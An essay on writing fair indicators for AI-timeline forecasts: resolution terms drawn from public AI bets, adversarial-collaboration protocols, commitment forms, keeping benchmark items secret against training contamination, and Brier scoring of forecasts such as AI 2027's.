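Marcus and Brundage revised one task, which had asked AI to convert "arbitrary" published proofs, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about that requirement. The new version requires success on all of 20 papers from different areas. The papers may rely only on results already in formal libraries, or on results that need no more than N extra pages of reading. N was listed as "TBA", so the task was still not fully specified.

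### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by January 1, 2026. They also offered a version lasting until 2030. Each version had one taker.

| Milestone | Problem or outcome |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a general knowledge exam | GPT-4 averaged 86.4%, but an average does not show every subject |
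| A training run using 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | A reader took this as the price of the machine, Barnett as the cost of one model |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems | Barnett later judged about 80% of the problems routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a coding test | Incorrect programs could pass the checks |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | AI reached this standard in July 2025 |
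| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes | Barnett still thought this one well chosen |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | The figures had to come from Tesla |

The careful resolution criteria were never needed. Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, expecting that any win would be a technicality, and Besiroglu conceded that December. The Olympiad gold, which Clark dates to July 2025, came more than a year later.

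Barnett's own review found poor reasoning behind almost every milestone. Random guessing gets 25% on MMLU, and training compute had been doubling every six months, a trend that would have pushed the cost past a billion dollars before the deadline. A list maker can catch such errors by extending each trend to the deadline before anyone signs.

### Eight things to write down

The bets suggest eight drafting rules. In order, they cover the system, the budget, human help, reliability, the data source, the deadline, the judge, and what happens if the source disappears.

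If an indicator does not name the AI system to be tested, the losing side can say that the wrong one was tested. The indicator also needs to name the scaffold around the model. On one test of professional work, the best pass rates Snorkel AI lists range from 6.6% with one scaffold to 25% with another, although some scaffolds were run with more models than others. Marcus and Brundage ruled out using ten completely separate systems and allowed some tailoring, but did not say how much.

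Each indicator should set a budget, so that readers can tell whether the skill it tests is affordable. Scientific American describes mathematics trials in which groups of models checking one another's work cost almost $1,000 and produced a wrong answer. A question on Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts, limits spending on computing to what a person would be paid for the same task. This is a good default for a timelines list, because skeptics and believers both care whether AI is cheaper than people. The cost of failed attempts should count toward the limit.

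The limit on human help is the easiest term to leave vague. In March 2025 Besiroglu bet Litt $250 against $750 that by 2030 AI would write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) allows the AI "no detailed guidance" on the mathematics. Marcus and Brundage's terms are inconsistent, since they allow ten person-weeks of effort per task but "little or no human involvement" in three of the tasks. It's better to list what people may do and log what they did.

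"Can do" might mean once or every time, so an indicator needs to state the required success rate. Alexander's terms required one good picture in ten, which a model with a 20% chance per picture would manage 89% of the time. Marcus and Brundage's proof task requires converting all 20 papers correctly, so an AI that converts 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time. A version on Manifold requires converting 75% of the mathematical proofs posted to the arXiv preprint server in 2029. An AI that converts 80% of proofs would pass that version but have about a 1% chance of passing Marcus and Brundage's.

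The data should come from a source neither side controls. Kling's *AI and the Economy* discusses a bet by the writer Freddie deBoer that the economy will stay normal. DeBoer chose official statistics to settle it because people can keep redefining "AGI". He loses if any single occupational category loses half its jobs by February 2029. Even official categories need checking, though, because some are small enough for that to happen even if the economy stays normal, as zeshen pointed out in *zeshen's Shortform*.

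An indicator that tests an ability must also say who will run the test. In January 2026 Cotra gave an 80% chance that AI could organize a child's birthday party by the end of the year. Cotra scored the forecast that August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and marked it "unclear". One AI assistant's answer was that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and another's was that it had not.

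An indicator needs a deadline for the event and a later date for the evidence. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets both. The philosopher William MacAskill and two allies staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, reaches at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The bet ends when the Bureau of Economic Analysis first publishes a figure for the final quarter of 2033, in early 2034. If the result is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the two sides wait for the bureau's third estimate. Later revisions do not reopen the bet. Measuring from the peak excludes a rebound from a recession. "Per person" means per human, even if official statistics come to count AI systems as part of the population.

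Both camps should name a judge and a deputy before they sign. Marcus and Brundage left their panel to be chosen by mutual agreement, but once a result is in sight, the losing side has little reason to agree to any judge. In another bet, Litt was both a bettor and the judge, which worked only because Litt was scrupulous. To settle terms like "Pulitzer-caliber", former prize jurors could rank unlabeled manuscripts by people and by AI, with a pass mark fixed in advance.

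Finally, a source may disappear because developers stop reporting results on an old benchmark or an agency stops publishing a statistic. If the indicator's wording does not cover this, a missing number counts as "no", which favors the skeptics. The wording should name a substitute source or declare the indicator void, in which case neither camp updates. Under the growth bet, such cases go to a neutral arbiter, but the parties have not yet chosen one.

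### Indicators as training targets

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won his bet but called it "a stupid bet". Developers can create training data for any known problem, and the five prompts had been public for three years. Marcus quickly found prompts on which ChatGPT 4o still failed, including one for a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear.

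Training on the five prompts probably explains little of the improvement. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison posted a newer model's picture of a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican on a bicycle. Willison (2026) was passing on a reader's suggestion that people start combining their favorite tests, which is an easy way to renew them. But in June 2025 nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out special training, and an indicator should not depend on trusting the developer.

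The remedy is to publish the method for producing test items and keep the items secret. A neutral party can hold them, or the testers can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that later proves nobody has changed the items. Marcus's reply suggests using the time a determined critic needs to find six clear failures as another indicator. In 2025 it took Marcus less than an hour. A developer could prepare for that test only by removing failures in general.

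Careful wording also biases a list toward the abilities that AI acquires first. Cotra chose forecasting tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and admitted that this also made them easier for AI. A list needs some tasks that only a human judge can grade, even though they are harder to settle.

### Unreleased models

The strongest models are often private, so public evidence arrives late. Google had announced Imagen before Alexander made the image bet, but took three months to let anyone run the prompts. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from an internal model, each costing under $2,000. As Willison noted, OpenAI did not mention failed attempts. Without the number of failures, readers cannot tell how reliably the model produces such results.

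The delay makes the absence of an indicator weaker evidence. In the earlier example, believers gave AI an 80% chance of passing a trial of research judgment in the fast scenario and 40% in the slow one, and a failure lowered their belief in the fast scenario from 60% to 33%. If outsiders would learn of a success by the deadline only 60% of the time, the chances of a publicly known success fall to 48% and 24%. Hearing of no success by then would have a likelihood ratio of 0.52/0.76, or about 0.68, and believers would drop only to 51%.

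One solution is to count only models that outsiders can test, though the indicator will then lag behind the laboratories' private models. Another is to count results from private models if anyone can check them. A proof qualifies, since it is valid whoever found it, but a company's statement that AI doubled its productivity does not. Whoever writes the indicator has to state which rule applies and allow some months after the deadline for evidence to come out.

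### Wording that loses the point

Litt conceded to Besiroglu in August 2026, although he said the condition had not yet been met. His explanation, quoted in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, is that he had imagined an AI able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any *Annals* paper, which turned out to be "definitely not true". Current models do excellent work in a small part of mathematics. According to MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026), the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers would have recommended an AI proof from May 2026 to the *Annals* "without hesitation", but that proof answered a question in geometry, and the bet was about number theory.

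The terms had also changed. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reproduces Litt's later summary, which compares the AI's work with the "best few papers" of 2025 and its cost with that of human experts. Besiroglu's version has neither phrase. Signing a single text prevents such discrepancies.

Numerical indicators can also fail to measure what they are meant to. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defined a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, and Nvidia's data center revenue falling below $8.5 billion in a quarter. AI shares could lose half their value without any of these happening.

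Before signing, each camp can write two short scenarios, one where the indicator occurs without the development it stands for and one where the development happens but the indicator doesn't occur. If either scenario sounds likely, the wording needs more work. A sentence stating the indicator's purpose also helps, if judges use it only when the rules don't settle a case.

### A worked rewrite

The first change to an indicator like "AI agents become truly useful" is to replace "truly useful" with a job that people already pay for, because believers could say the original was met in 2025 and skeptics could deny it forever. Taylor's collection includes a suitable forecast by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who gave a median date of 2028 for AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing ones. The job is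 messy enough for skeptics and requires no physical work, which believers might consider a separate problem.

The indicator "An AI agent does a small business's taxes" could be met by a private model tuned to one company's books. A stricter version requires an agent on public sale and has testers choose the businesses at random only after the agent's settings are final. Choosing them this late also prevents the developer from training the agent on the test cases.

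The budget is $500 per return, an illustrative figure that the camps should replace with what local tax preparers charge. The owner may spend up to an hour answering questions, as they would for any accountant, and may get the agent past a website's check for robots, but nobody may correct the agent's work.

For reliability, the agent must get 36 of 40 returns right. An agent that gets 80% of returns right over the long run would pass by luck about 8% of the time, and one that gets 95% right would pass about 95% of the time. If the test instead required nine of ten returns to be right, the weaker agent would pass 38% of the time.

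Each camp names one accountant to grade the returns. The testers mix in 20 returns by human preparers and remove the labels, so that neither accountant can favor or punish the AI. The human results also show whether the standard is realistic. The finished indicator reads:

> By December 31, 2028, an AI agent on public sale since September 30, 2028, or earlier prepares correct tax returns for at least 36 of 40 small US businesses. Testers named by both camps fix the agent's settings, then draw the businesses at random from volunteers. The agent starts from the owner's raw records and costs at most $500 per return, including failed attempts. The owner may answer questions for one hour and complete checks meant to block bots, but nobody may correct the work. A return is correct if it contains no invented records and the tax due is within 1% of the right amount. Two accountants, one named by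 each camp, grade the returns without knowing who prepared them, and a third, named now, settles disagreements. The testers publish results and logs by March 31, 2029. If they do not complete the test by the deadline, the indicator is void.

As the two stories show, an agent could still pass even if hardly any business owner trusted it with a return, and a skeptic would not call such an agent useful. A companion indicator should cover this gap. It could be the share of small businesses that report in a yearly survey that an AI agent prepared their last return without a paid preparer.

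Each camp then states how likely a pass is in the fast scenario and in the slow one. If both camps say about 90% for both scenarios, the indicator is useless even though its wording is sound, and they should pick a harder job.

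## Getting both camps to commit before the result

People often agree that a test is fair and then reject its result. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled a disagreement with his wife and fellow psychologist, Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. Kahneman would design an experiment, get Treisman to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and then obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a plausible reason it fitted her theory after all. When she eventually designed a test of his view, he did the same.

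People find it easier to defend a theory against a test once they know the result, an advantage Kahneman called the "15 IQ point benefit". Before the result, they reason forward from their theory and provisionally accept the test, because the extra twist that would save the theory is hard to find. Afterward, they can find it by working backward from the result. They don't feel that they are breaking a promise, because they now think their only mistake was to believe the experiment proved anything.

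Even with good resolution criteria, both camps may agree that an indicator has occurred and then decide that it never meant much. Each camp therefore also has to commit beforehand to what it will conclude from the result.

### The adversarial collaboration protocol

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out rules for opponents who want to test their disagreement together. Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig were the opponents and Barbara Mellers was the arbiter. The method was not quite new, as the journal noted in an *Erratum* (2001), because Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already worked in a similar way. The protocol has eight steps:

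1. Anyone tempted to write a critique considers proposing joint research instead. If the disagreement runs deep, the opponents ask a colleague they trust to act as arbiter.
2. The opponents design a first study together. Each identifies results that would change their mind at least somewhat, and says how they would interpret results they don't expect. The arbiter records the answers.
3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication that both accept.
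4. Both accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each may then propose one more experiment.
5. They agree to publish together. If they still disagree, each writes a separate discussion, and the arbiter enforces a length fixed beforehand.
6. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one opponent if the other stops cooperating.
7. Everyone works to agreed deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
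8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish.

The fourth step is useful, even though it looks like a weakness, because it gives an opponent who thinks of a new explanation one chance to test it instead of letting them assert it indefinitely.

The original dispute was over an error that Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found. When they described an outspoken philosophy graduate named Linda, most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A later version asked how many of a group of women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists". Hertwig suspected that the word "and" had misled people, because a phrase like "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group. He expected the error to disappear if the question said "and are" instead, while Kahneman expected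 it to remain.

Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | "and" feminists | "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, designed jointly | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig, with no other items to judge | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman, with five other items to rank | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

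The first experiment favored Kahneman. Hertwig used his extra study to remove an unrelated item from the questionnaire, and the conjunction error disappeared when the question used the wording "and are". Kahneman called this a complete surprise. He then added more items, and the error returned. Both men conceded some points, but Mellers and colleagues reported that they still disagreed. Twenty years later, a replication with 1,032 participants, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, supported Kahneman's side on the Linda problem.

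### Recording probabilities as well as words

Under the 2001 protocol, opponents give an interpretation, but the protocol doesn't specify how strongly they must hold it. *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration* (Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston, 2023) proposes treating the whole exercise as Bayesian updating. A study then doesn't have to be decisive, because each result adds to a running total of evidence for the competing theories, measured on a common scale.

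An AI list could apply the idea by having each camp set the probabilities for its own scenario. In the earlier example about trials of research judgment, believers gave AI an 80% chance of passing in the fast scenario, and skeptics gave it a 10% chance in the slow one. With those figures, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 8 and a failure has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Neither camp can complain that its opponents misstated its view. If one camp hedges by calling everything 50% likely, the results will favor a camp that makes sharper predictions and gets them right.

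A collaboration now under way shows how detailed such predictions can be. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments on how people judge distance, area and motion near the eye's blind spot. Supporters of one theory of consciousness predict that space there may seem smaller. Supporters of a second predict judgments that are right on average but more variable, and supporters of a third predict little or no distortion. The researchers published simulated results for all three theories in advance. Both laboratories and the three theory leaders must agree to any later change to the plan, and each change is recorded publicly with a reason.

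One prediction is still too loose. The third theory allows a "modest" effect, which the protocol defines as one that reaches modest statistical significance. But significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. An AI skeptic who allows for a "modest" speed-up in research should give a figure, such as less than a doubling.

### The Cogitate study

A much larger adversarial collaboration, by the Cogitate Consortium, tested two other rival theories of consciousness. Supporters of integrated information theory hold that consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and that it is located mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory hold that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to this.

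*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories had helped to register the predictions, the pass marks and the meaning of each outcome, and neutral teams collected and analyzed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and 102 with sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. For the two scanning methods, the teams used a third of the data to settle the analysis and the rest to test the predictions.

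| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity show what a person sees? | At the back, and adding the front does not help | At the front too | Both areas showed whether it was a face or an object, but the front gave little or no sign of which way a face pointed |
| What happens while the image stays visible? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The front responds briefly when the image appears and again when it goes | The back passed, though information about orientation faded; the front responded at the start but not at the end |
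| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and the specialized visual areas, briefly | Neither pattern appeared on the registered measure; an exploratory one favored the global workspace |

The most serious failures were that the long synchronization predicted by integrated information theory and the second response predicted by global workspace theory did not appear. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pair of responses. Ten electrodes elsewhere did, so the method could detect the pattern.

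The supporters of integrated information theory counted the first two predictions as successes. They admitted that the third had failed but thought poor coverage was quite possibly the cause, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front of the brain. They also suggested that the synchronization might occur at lower frequencies, and objected that the analysts hadn't followed the registered rule for choosing electrodes. This last objection is the most credible because anyone can check it against the plan. A list maker can prevent the complaint about coverage by having both camps name beforehand the smallest sample they will accept.

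On the other side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* stressed that several analyses had confirmed key predictions, including a brief response 200 to 800 milliseconds after an image appears. But the main challenge concerned what happens when the image disappears, and Ferrante and colleagues give a window of 300 to 500 milliseconds for the prediction.

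Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. They had recognized from the start that theorists could change their claims about brain areas and keep the mathematical core. The philosophical paper *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* similarly argues that all three predictions were rather peripheral and relied on many further assumptions. Similar revisions are open to AI forecasters. Believers can move their dates and still expect self-improvement, and skeptics can concede that AI has an ability and still expect slow adoption. Each camp should therefore say which part of its view an indicator could count against.

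According to The New York Times (2025), the project also took seven years, from the start of planning in 2018 to publication, and still ran into the kind of aggressive conflict its organizers had hoped to avoid. A list with entries due in 2028 cannot take that long to produce.

### Do participants change their minds?

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations whether anyone had updated their beliefs. Ten said someone had, seven said no one had, and the researchers classed the other twelve answers as complicated. Nobody thought the results had favored the opponent's view over their own, and five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. Even so, 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

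These figures probably make the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Those who did reply were describing their own changes in belief, and there was no record of what they had believed beforehand. But a small change may have been the correct response, because many of the projects found that each side was right in some conditions.

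Kahneman was more pessimistic, saying that people "simply don't change their minds about anything that matters". He had publicly retracted a chapter of his book after other researchers discredited the experiments in it, then noticed that his view of how the mind works had not changed at all. He still thought such contests worthwhile because of their effect on the audience. The researchers behind the discredited experiments never conceded, but graduate students learned not to stake their careers on the subject.

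A timeline list may change the minds of officials, funders and younger researchers rather than those of the best-known believers and skeptics, who have the most to lose by conceding. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting a theory's less prominent supporters when its main proponents refuse to take part. They also found that participants valued junior colleagues, who are often less attached to a theory, and written agreements that served "almost as a contract".

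Some people will refuse, at least at first. Two critics whom Kahneman had considered friends turned down his offer of an adversarial collaboration, and one of them said a controversy would be more interesting. They later wrote a joint piece with him instead of exchanging the usual hostile comments. When he worked with Gary Klein, a leading defender of expert intuition, both men had to overcome objections from their own allies. An invitation to join an AI indicator list should therefore offer people some benefit, since joining means risking being proved wrong. Scholars told Isch and colleagues that they had joined adversarial collaborations to resolve conflicting results, to improve their chances of publication, or to replace a hostile comment with something more useful.

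### Forecasts, bets, readings and promises

A camp can bind itself in several ways, and they differ in what a broken commitment costs.

| Commitment | Cost of breaking it | Who is likely to refuse, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Public conditional forecast: "If AI passes, I will put the fast scenario at 32%" | Some reputation, if anybody keeps the record | People who think such probabilities are false precision |
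| Bet | The stake, or a name for not paying | Believers who expect money to matter less after strong AGI; people who dislike gambling |
| Pre-registered reading: "If AI passes, I will stop saying that it can only do the engineering" | An obvious contradiction of one's own words | People who think near-term events have no bearing on their thesis |
| Promise of action: "If AI passes, I will support this rule" | The trust of allies and opponents, just when a vote or signature is needed | Officials who cannot bind their successors; people who oppose the rule for other reasons |

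Forecasts are easy to make, but people may predict their own reactions badly, as the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration showed. Readings are easier for the public to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor might refuse to sign a reading about a laboratory breakthrough, but they could sign one about adoption.

People who lose a bet have to pay, but they don't have to change their beliefs. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch lost and paid, but according to Nautilus, the leading theorists were unlikely to change their minds. A bet also shows only whether each person thinks the outcome is more or less likely than the agreed odds imply.

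Paying believers up front addresses their reason for refusing to bet. Suppose a skeptic gives a believer $1,000 now, and the believer repays $2,000 in 2033 if the slow scenario has come true. A believer who gives the fast scenario a 60% chance expects to repay $800 on average. A skeptic who gives it a 5% chance expects to get back $1,900, a better return than most savings accounts offer. However, the skeptic has to trust the believer to save enough money to repay the debt.

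Promises of action are useful because people can keep them without joining the other camp. In the earlier trial of research judgment, a pass would raise skeptics' probability of the fast scenario from 5% to 32%, and a failure would lower believers' from 60% to 33%. Suppose both camps think that requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does would bring four units of benefit in the fast scenario and one unit of harm in the slow one. The rule would then be worth having if the fast scenario is more than 20% likely. Skeptics would oppose it now but could promise to support it after a pass, while still thinking the slow scenario more likely.

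Believers would support that rule whatever happened, so their promise has to concern a policy that would do more harm if timelines are slow. If a licensing scheme for large training runs would do as much harm in the slow scenario as good in the fast one, it is worth adopting only if the fast scenario is more than 50% likely. Believers who put that probability at 60% favor the scheme, and could promise to stop campaigning for it if AI fails. The exchange is fair because each camp visibly gives something up. It would not work for someone who opposes licensing because it would entrench the largest companies, since evidence about timelines doesn't address that objection.

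Individuals probably only need to give a forecast and say in advance how they would interpret the result. Organizations should also promise what they will do in response, because outsiders can see how an organization lobbies far more easily than what its staff believe.

### Who picks the questions, and who moves the goalposts?

Skeptics complain that believers choose the questions. They have a point, because the people most likely to list the signs of an event are those who worry about it. *Agreement on AGI canary signals?* (Wood, 2023) describes a survey on the transition to AGI that asked which signs should show that AI was about to move catastrophically beyond human control. That question can only produce a list of reasons for alarm. Wood noticed this and planned to ask in the next round which signs should lower people's estimates.

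Kahneman thought that theorists do not realize how much their own experiments favor them, because they pick the ones they intuitively expect to work. Each camp should therefore write half the entries on the list. A camp may remove one of the other camp's entries only if it offers a replacement that would move its own forecast at least as far. The same rule protects believers when skeptics run the project, which is a concern with CRUX.

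Believers complain that skeptics move the goalposts. One of Wood's respondents said people had treated protein folding as a surprising feat only until AI had largely solved it. Another no longer considered the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, a good warning sign. Moving a goalpost can be honest, since a test sometimes turns out to be easier than expected, but it can also be a way to avoid ever being proved wrong. Believers do this too when they blame each failure on poor software tools.

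The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to distinguish what Kahneman summarized as progressive refinement from defensive degeneration. A refinement should lead to new predictions. So a camp may revise its reading of an indicator once, if it also makes a dated prediction that its opponents would not make. A skeptic who decides that the trial was too easy has to name a harder one and a date before which AI will fail it. Until then, the original result counts in full.

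### The commitment form

Here is a form for one indicator, filled in with the illustrative numbers from the trial of research judgment.

| Line | Skeptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator and deadline | AI passes repeated trials of research judgment by the end of 2028 | The same |
| My probability of the fast scenario now | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pass in the fast scenario | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of a pass in the slow scenario | 10% | 40% |
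| If AI passes, I will conclude | 32%; research judgment is not a lasting barrier | 75%; my main doubt is now computing power |
| If AI does not pass, I will conclude | 0.6%; I will still watch for a later pass | 33%; the slow scenario is now more likely |
| What I will do | After a pass, support the reporting rule | Without a pass, stop campaigning for licensing |
| Part of my view at risk | That AI will keep failing at research judgment | That automated engineering soon leads to automated research |
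| Excuses I give up now | "The graders were lenient"; "the papers were easy" | "The tools were poor"; "a private model would have passed" |
| The one excuse I keep, and its test | The AI had seen the papers; the arbiter searches for leaks | The budget ran out; one repeat with twice the money |

The line on excuses is the hardest to fill in because, as Kahneman noted, people find their best excuses after the result. The arbiter can try to draw these out early by asking each camp to imagine that the unwelcome result has just arrived and spend an hour explaining it away. The camp then writes its excuses on the form and, for each one, either agrees not to use it or says how to test it. Nobody has shown that people are as inventive after an imagined defeat as after a real one, so the form still allows one later revision.

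A camp can give up an excuse and still think it might be true. The skeptic's 10% already covers every way in which AI could pass in a slow world, including lenient grading, which perhaps accounts for 6 of the 10 points. If AI passes, the skeptic may well suspect the graders, but the 32% already allows for that suspicion, and going back to 5% because of it would count it twice. Similarly, the believer's 20% chance of failure in the fast scenario already includes failures caused by poor tools.

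Before anyone signs, the arbiter checks that the two conclusions follow from the first three probabilities. Both camps then submit their forms at the same time, so neither can adjust its numbers after seeing the other's. The arbiter publishes the forms before the first trial begins.

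## Keeping the list and scoring it

The commitment forms fix what each camp will conclude, but the list has to last for years, during which AI companies will replace their models every few months, tests will become too easy, and some signatories will lose interest. Somebody has to log the results, replace outdated indicators and score the forecasts without letting either camp rewrite its commitments.

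### How often to review

A yearly review is too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by the people who write an annual AI safety report, acknowledges this and cites a study in which the best AI's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025.

Quarterly reviews are a reasonable compromise, but they take staff time. The *AI 2027* team planned to update its forecasts every quarter in 2026, but its second update was late, partly because the team was finishing its next big scenario.

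Frequent reviews also create more opportunities to reinterpret awkward results. The keeper of the list should therefore log results as they arrive but change entries only at scheduled reviews, and no change should affect forecasts already filed.

### Retiring and adding indicators

Tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years now saturate within months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best AI score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

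At each review, the keeper can ask both camps for new forecasts and retire any indicator whose likelihood ratio both now put close to 1, say between 0.8 and 1.25. For a test with a numerical score, the keeper should start looking for a successor when AI reaches about 70%. AI systems can then take both tests for at least one quarter to show whether the systems that do well on the old test also do well on the new one.

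A retired indicator should stay in the record, because dropping it can make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. In February 2026 the *AI 2027* team estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August it raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. But *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* discloses that the team had removed old predictions from the comparison, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, one of which had been among its worst. Some of the increase may come from the removal, so whoever keeps the list should publish such figures both with and without the retired entries.

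The team's biggest error in August was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey it had chosen showed no increase, and the team wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. The team may be right, but people rarely question a measure when it shows they were correct. The team should still count the miss, and it can add the better measure to the list as a new entry.

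A new indicator should be scored only on results that come in after both camps have filed forecasts for it, because whoever proposes an indicator has usually seen some early results. If a believer suggests AI revenue in the middle of a boom, for example, the growth so far can't be used to judge who predicted it. Indicators should also be added in pairs, one from each camp, to keep the list balanced.

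### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

In the earlier example, skeptics gave AI a 14% chance overall of passing the trial of research judgment, and believers gave it 64%.

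| | Skeptics | Believers |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes | (0.14 − 1)² = 0.74 | (0.64 − 1)² = 0.13 |
| AI does not pass | (0.14 − 0)² = 0.02 | (0.64 − 0)² = 0.41 |

Forecasters cannot expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. A skeptic who believes the probability is 14% can expect a score of about 0.120 by reporting 14%, and a worse score of about 0.129 by reporting 5% to look tougher.

Counting hits is simpler but much less informative. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in public. Of 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. A hit rate of 48% would be excellent for long shots and poor for near-certainties, but a count of hits doesn't show how likely each prediction seemed beforehand.

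### How the *AI 2027* team graded itself

The February estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which covers events up to the end of 2025. The separate results varied widely.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
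| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in computing power | Rapid | Mostly on pace |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | Rising | Far behind |

The team's choice of average also affected the result. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. The team preferred the category average because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considers a poor guide to what AI can do. It deserves some credit for choosing the less flattering method, but whoever keeps a list should choose the method before the results come in. The time-horizon prediction also had two grades, because the team's original graph contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph and 104% of the pace in the model behind it.

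The speed-up of AI research, on which the whole scenario depends, scored only 17%. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that the figure measured the pace of progress, and that it was low mostly because the team had revised the starting point. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomized trial in which open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, which led the team to lower its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

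A hiker thinks she is at kilometer 10 of a trail and plans to reach kilometer 20 by nightfall. She is actually at kilometer 3, and by nightfall she reaches kilometer 11. Measured from where she thought she started, she has covered one of the ten planned kilometers, although she walked eight. In replies to readers, AI Futures Project said its low grade was "arguably" unfair for this reason. That argument is valid for the speed of progress, but the hiker is still nine kilometers short, and the scenario's dates depend on the level of progress as well as the speed.

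The team's timelines grew longer over 2025, then shortened again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The team defines an automated coder as AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers.

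Most of the stated reasons concerned METR's time horizon, which the team had said in February it would watch. Newly tested models stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, citing how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. Skeptics could fairly object that this lowered the requirement because of a general impression.

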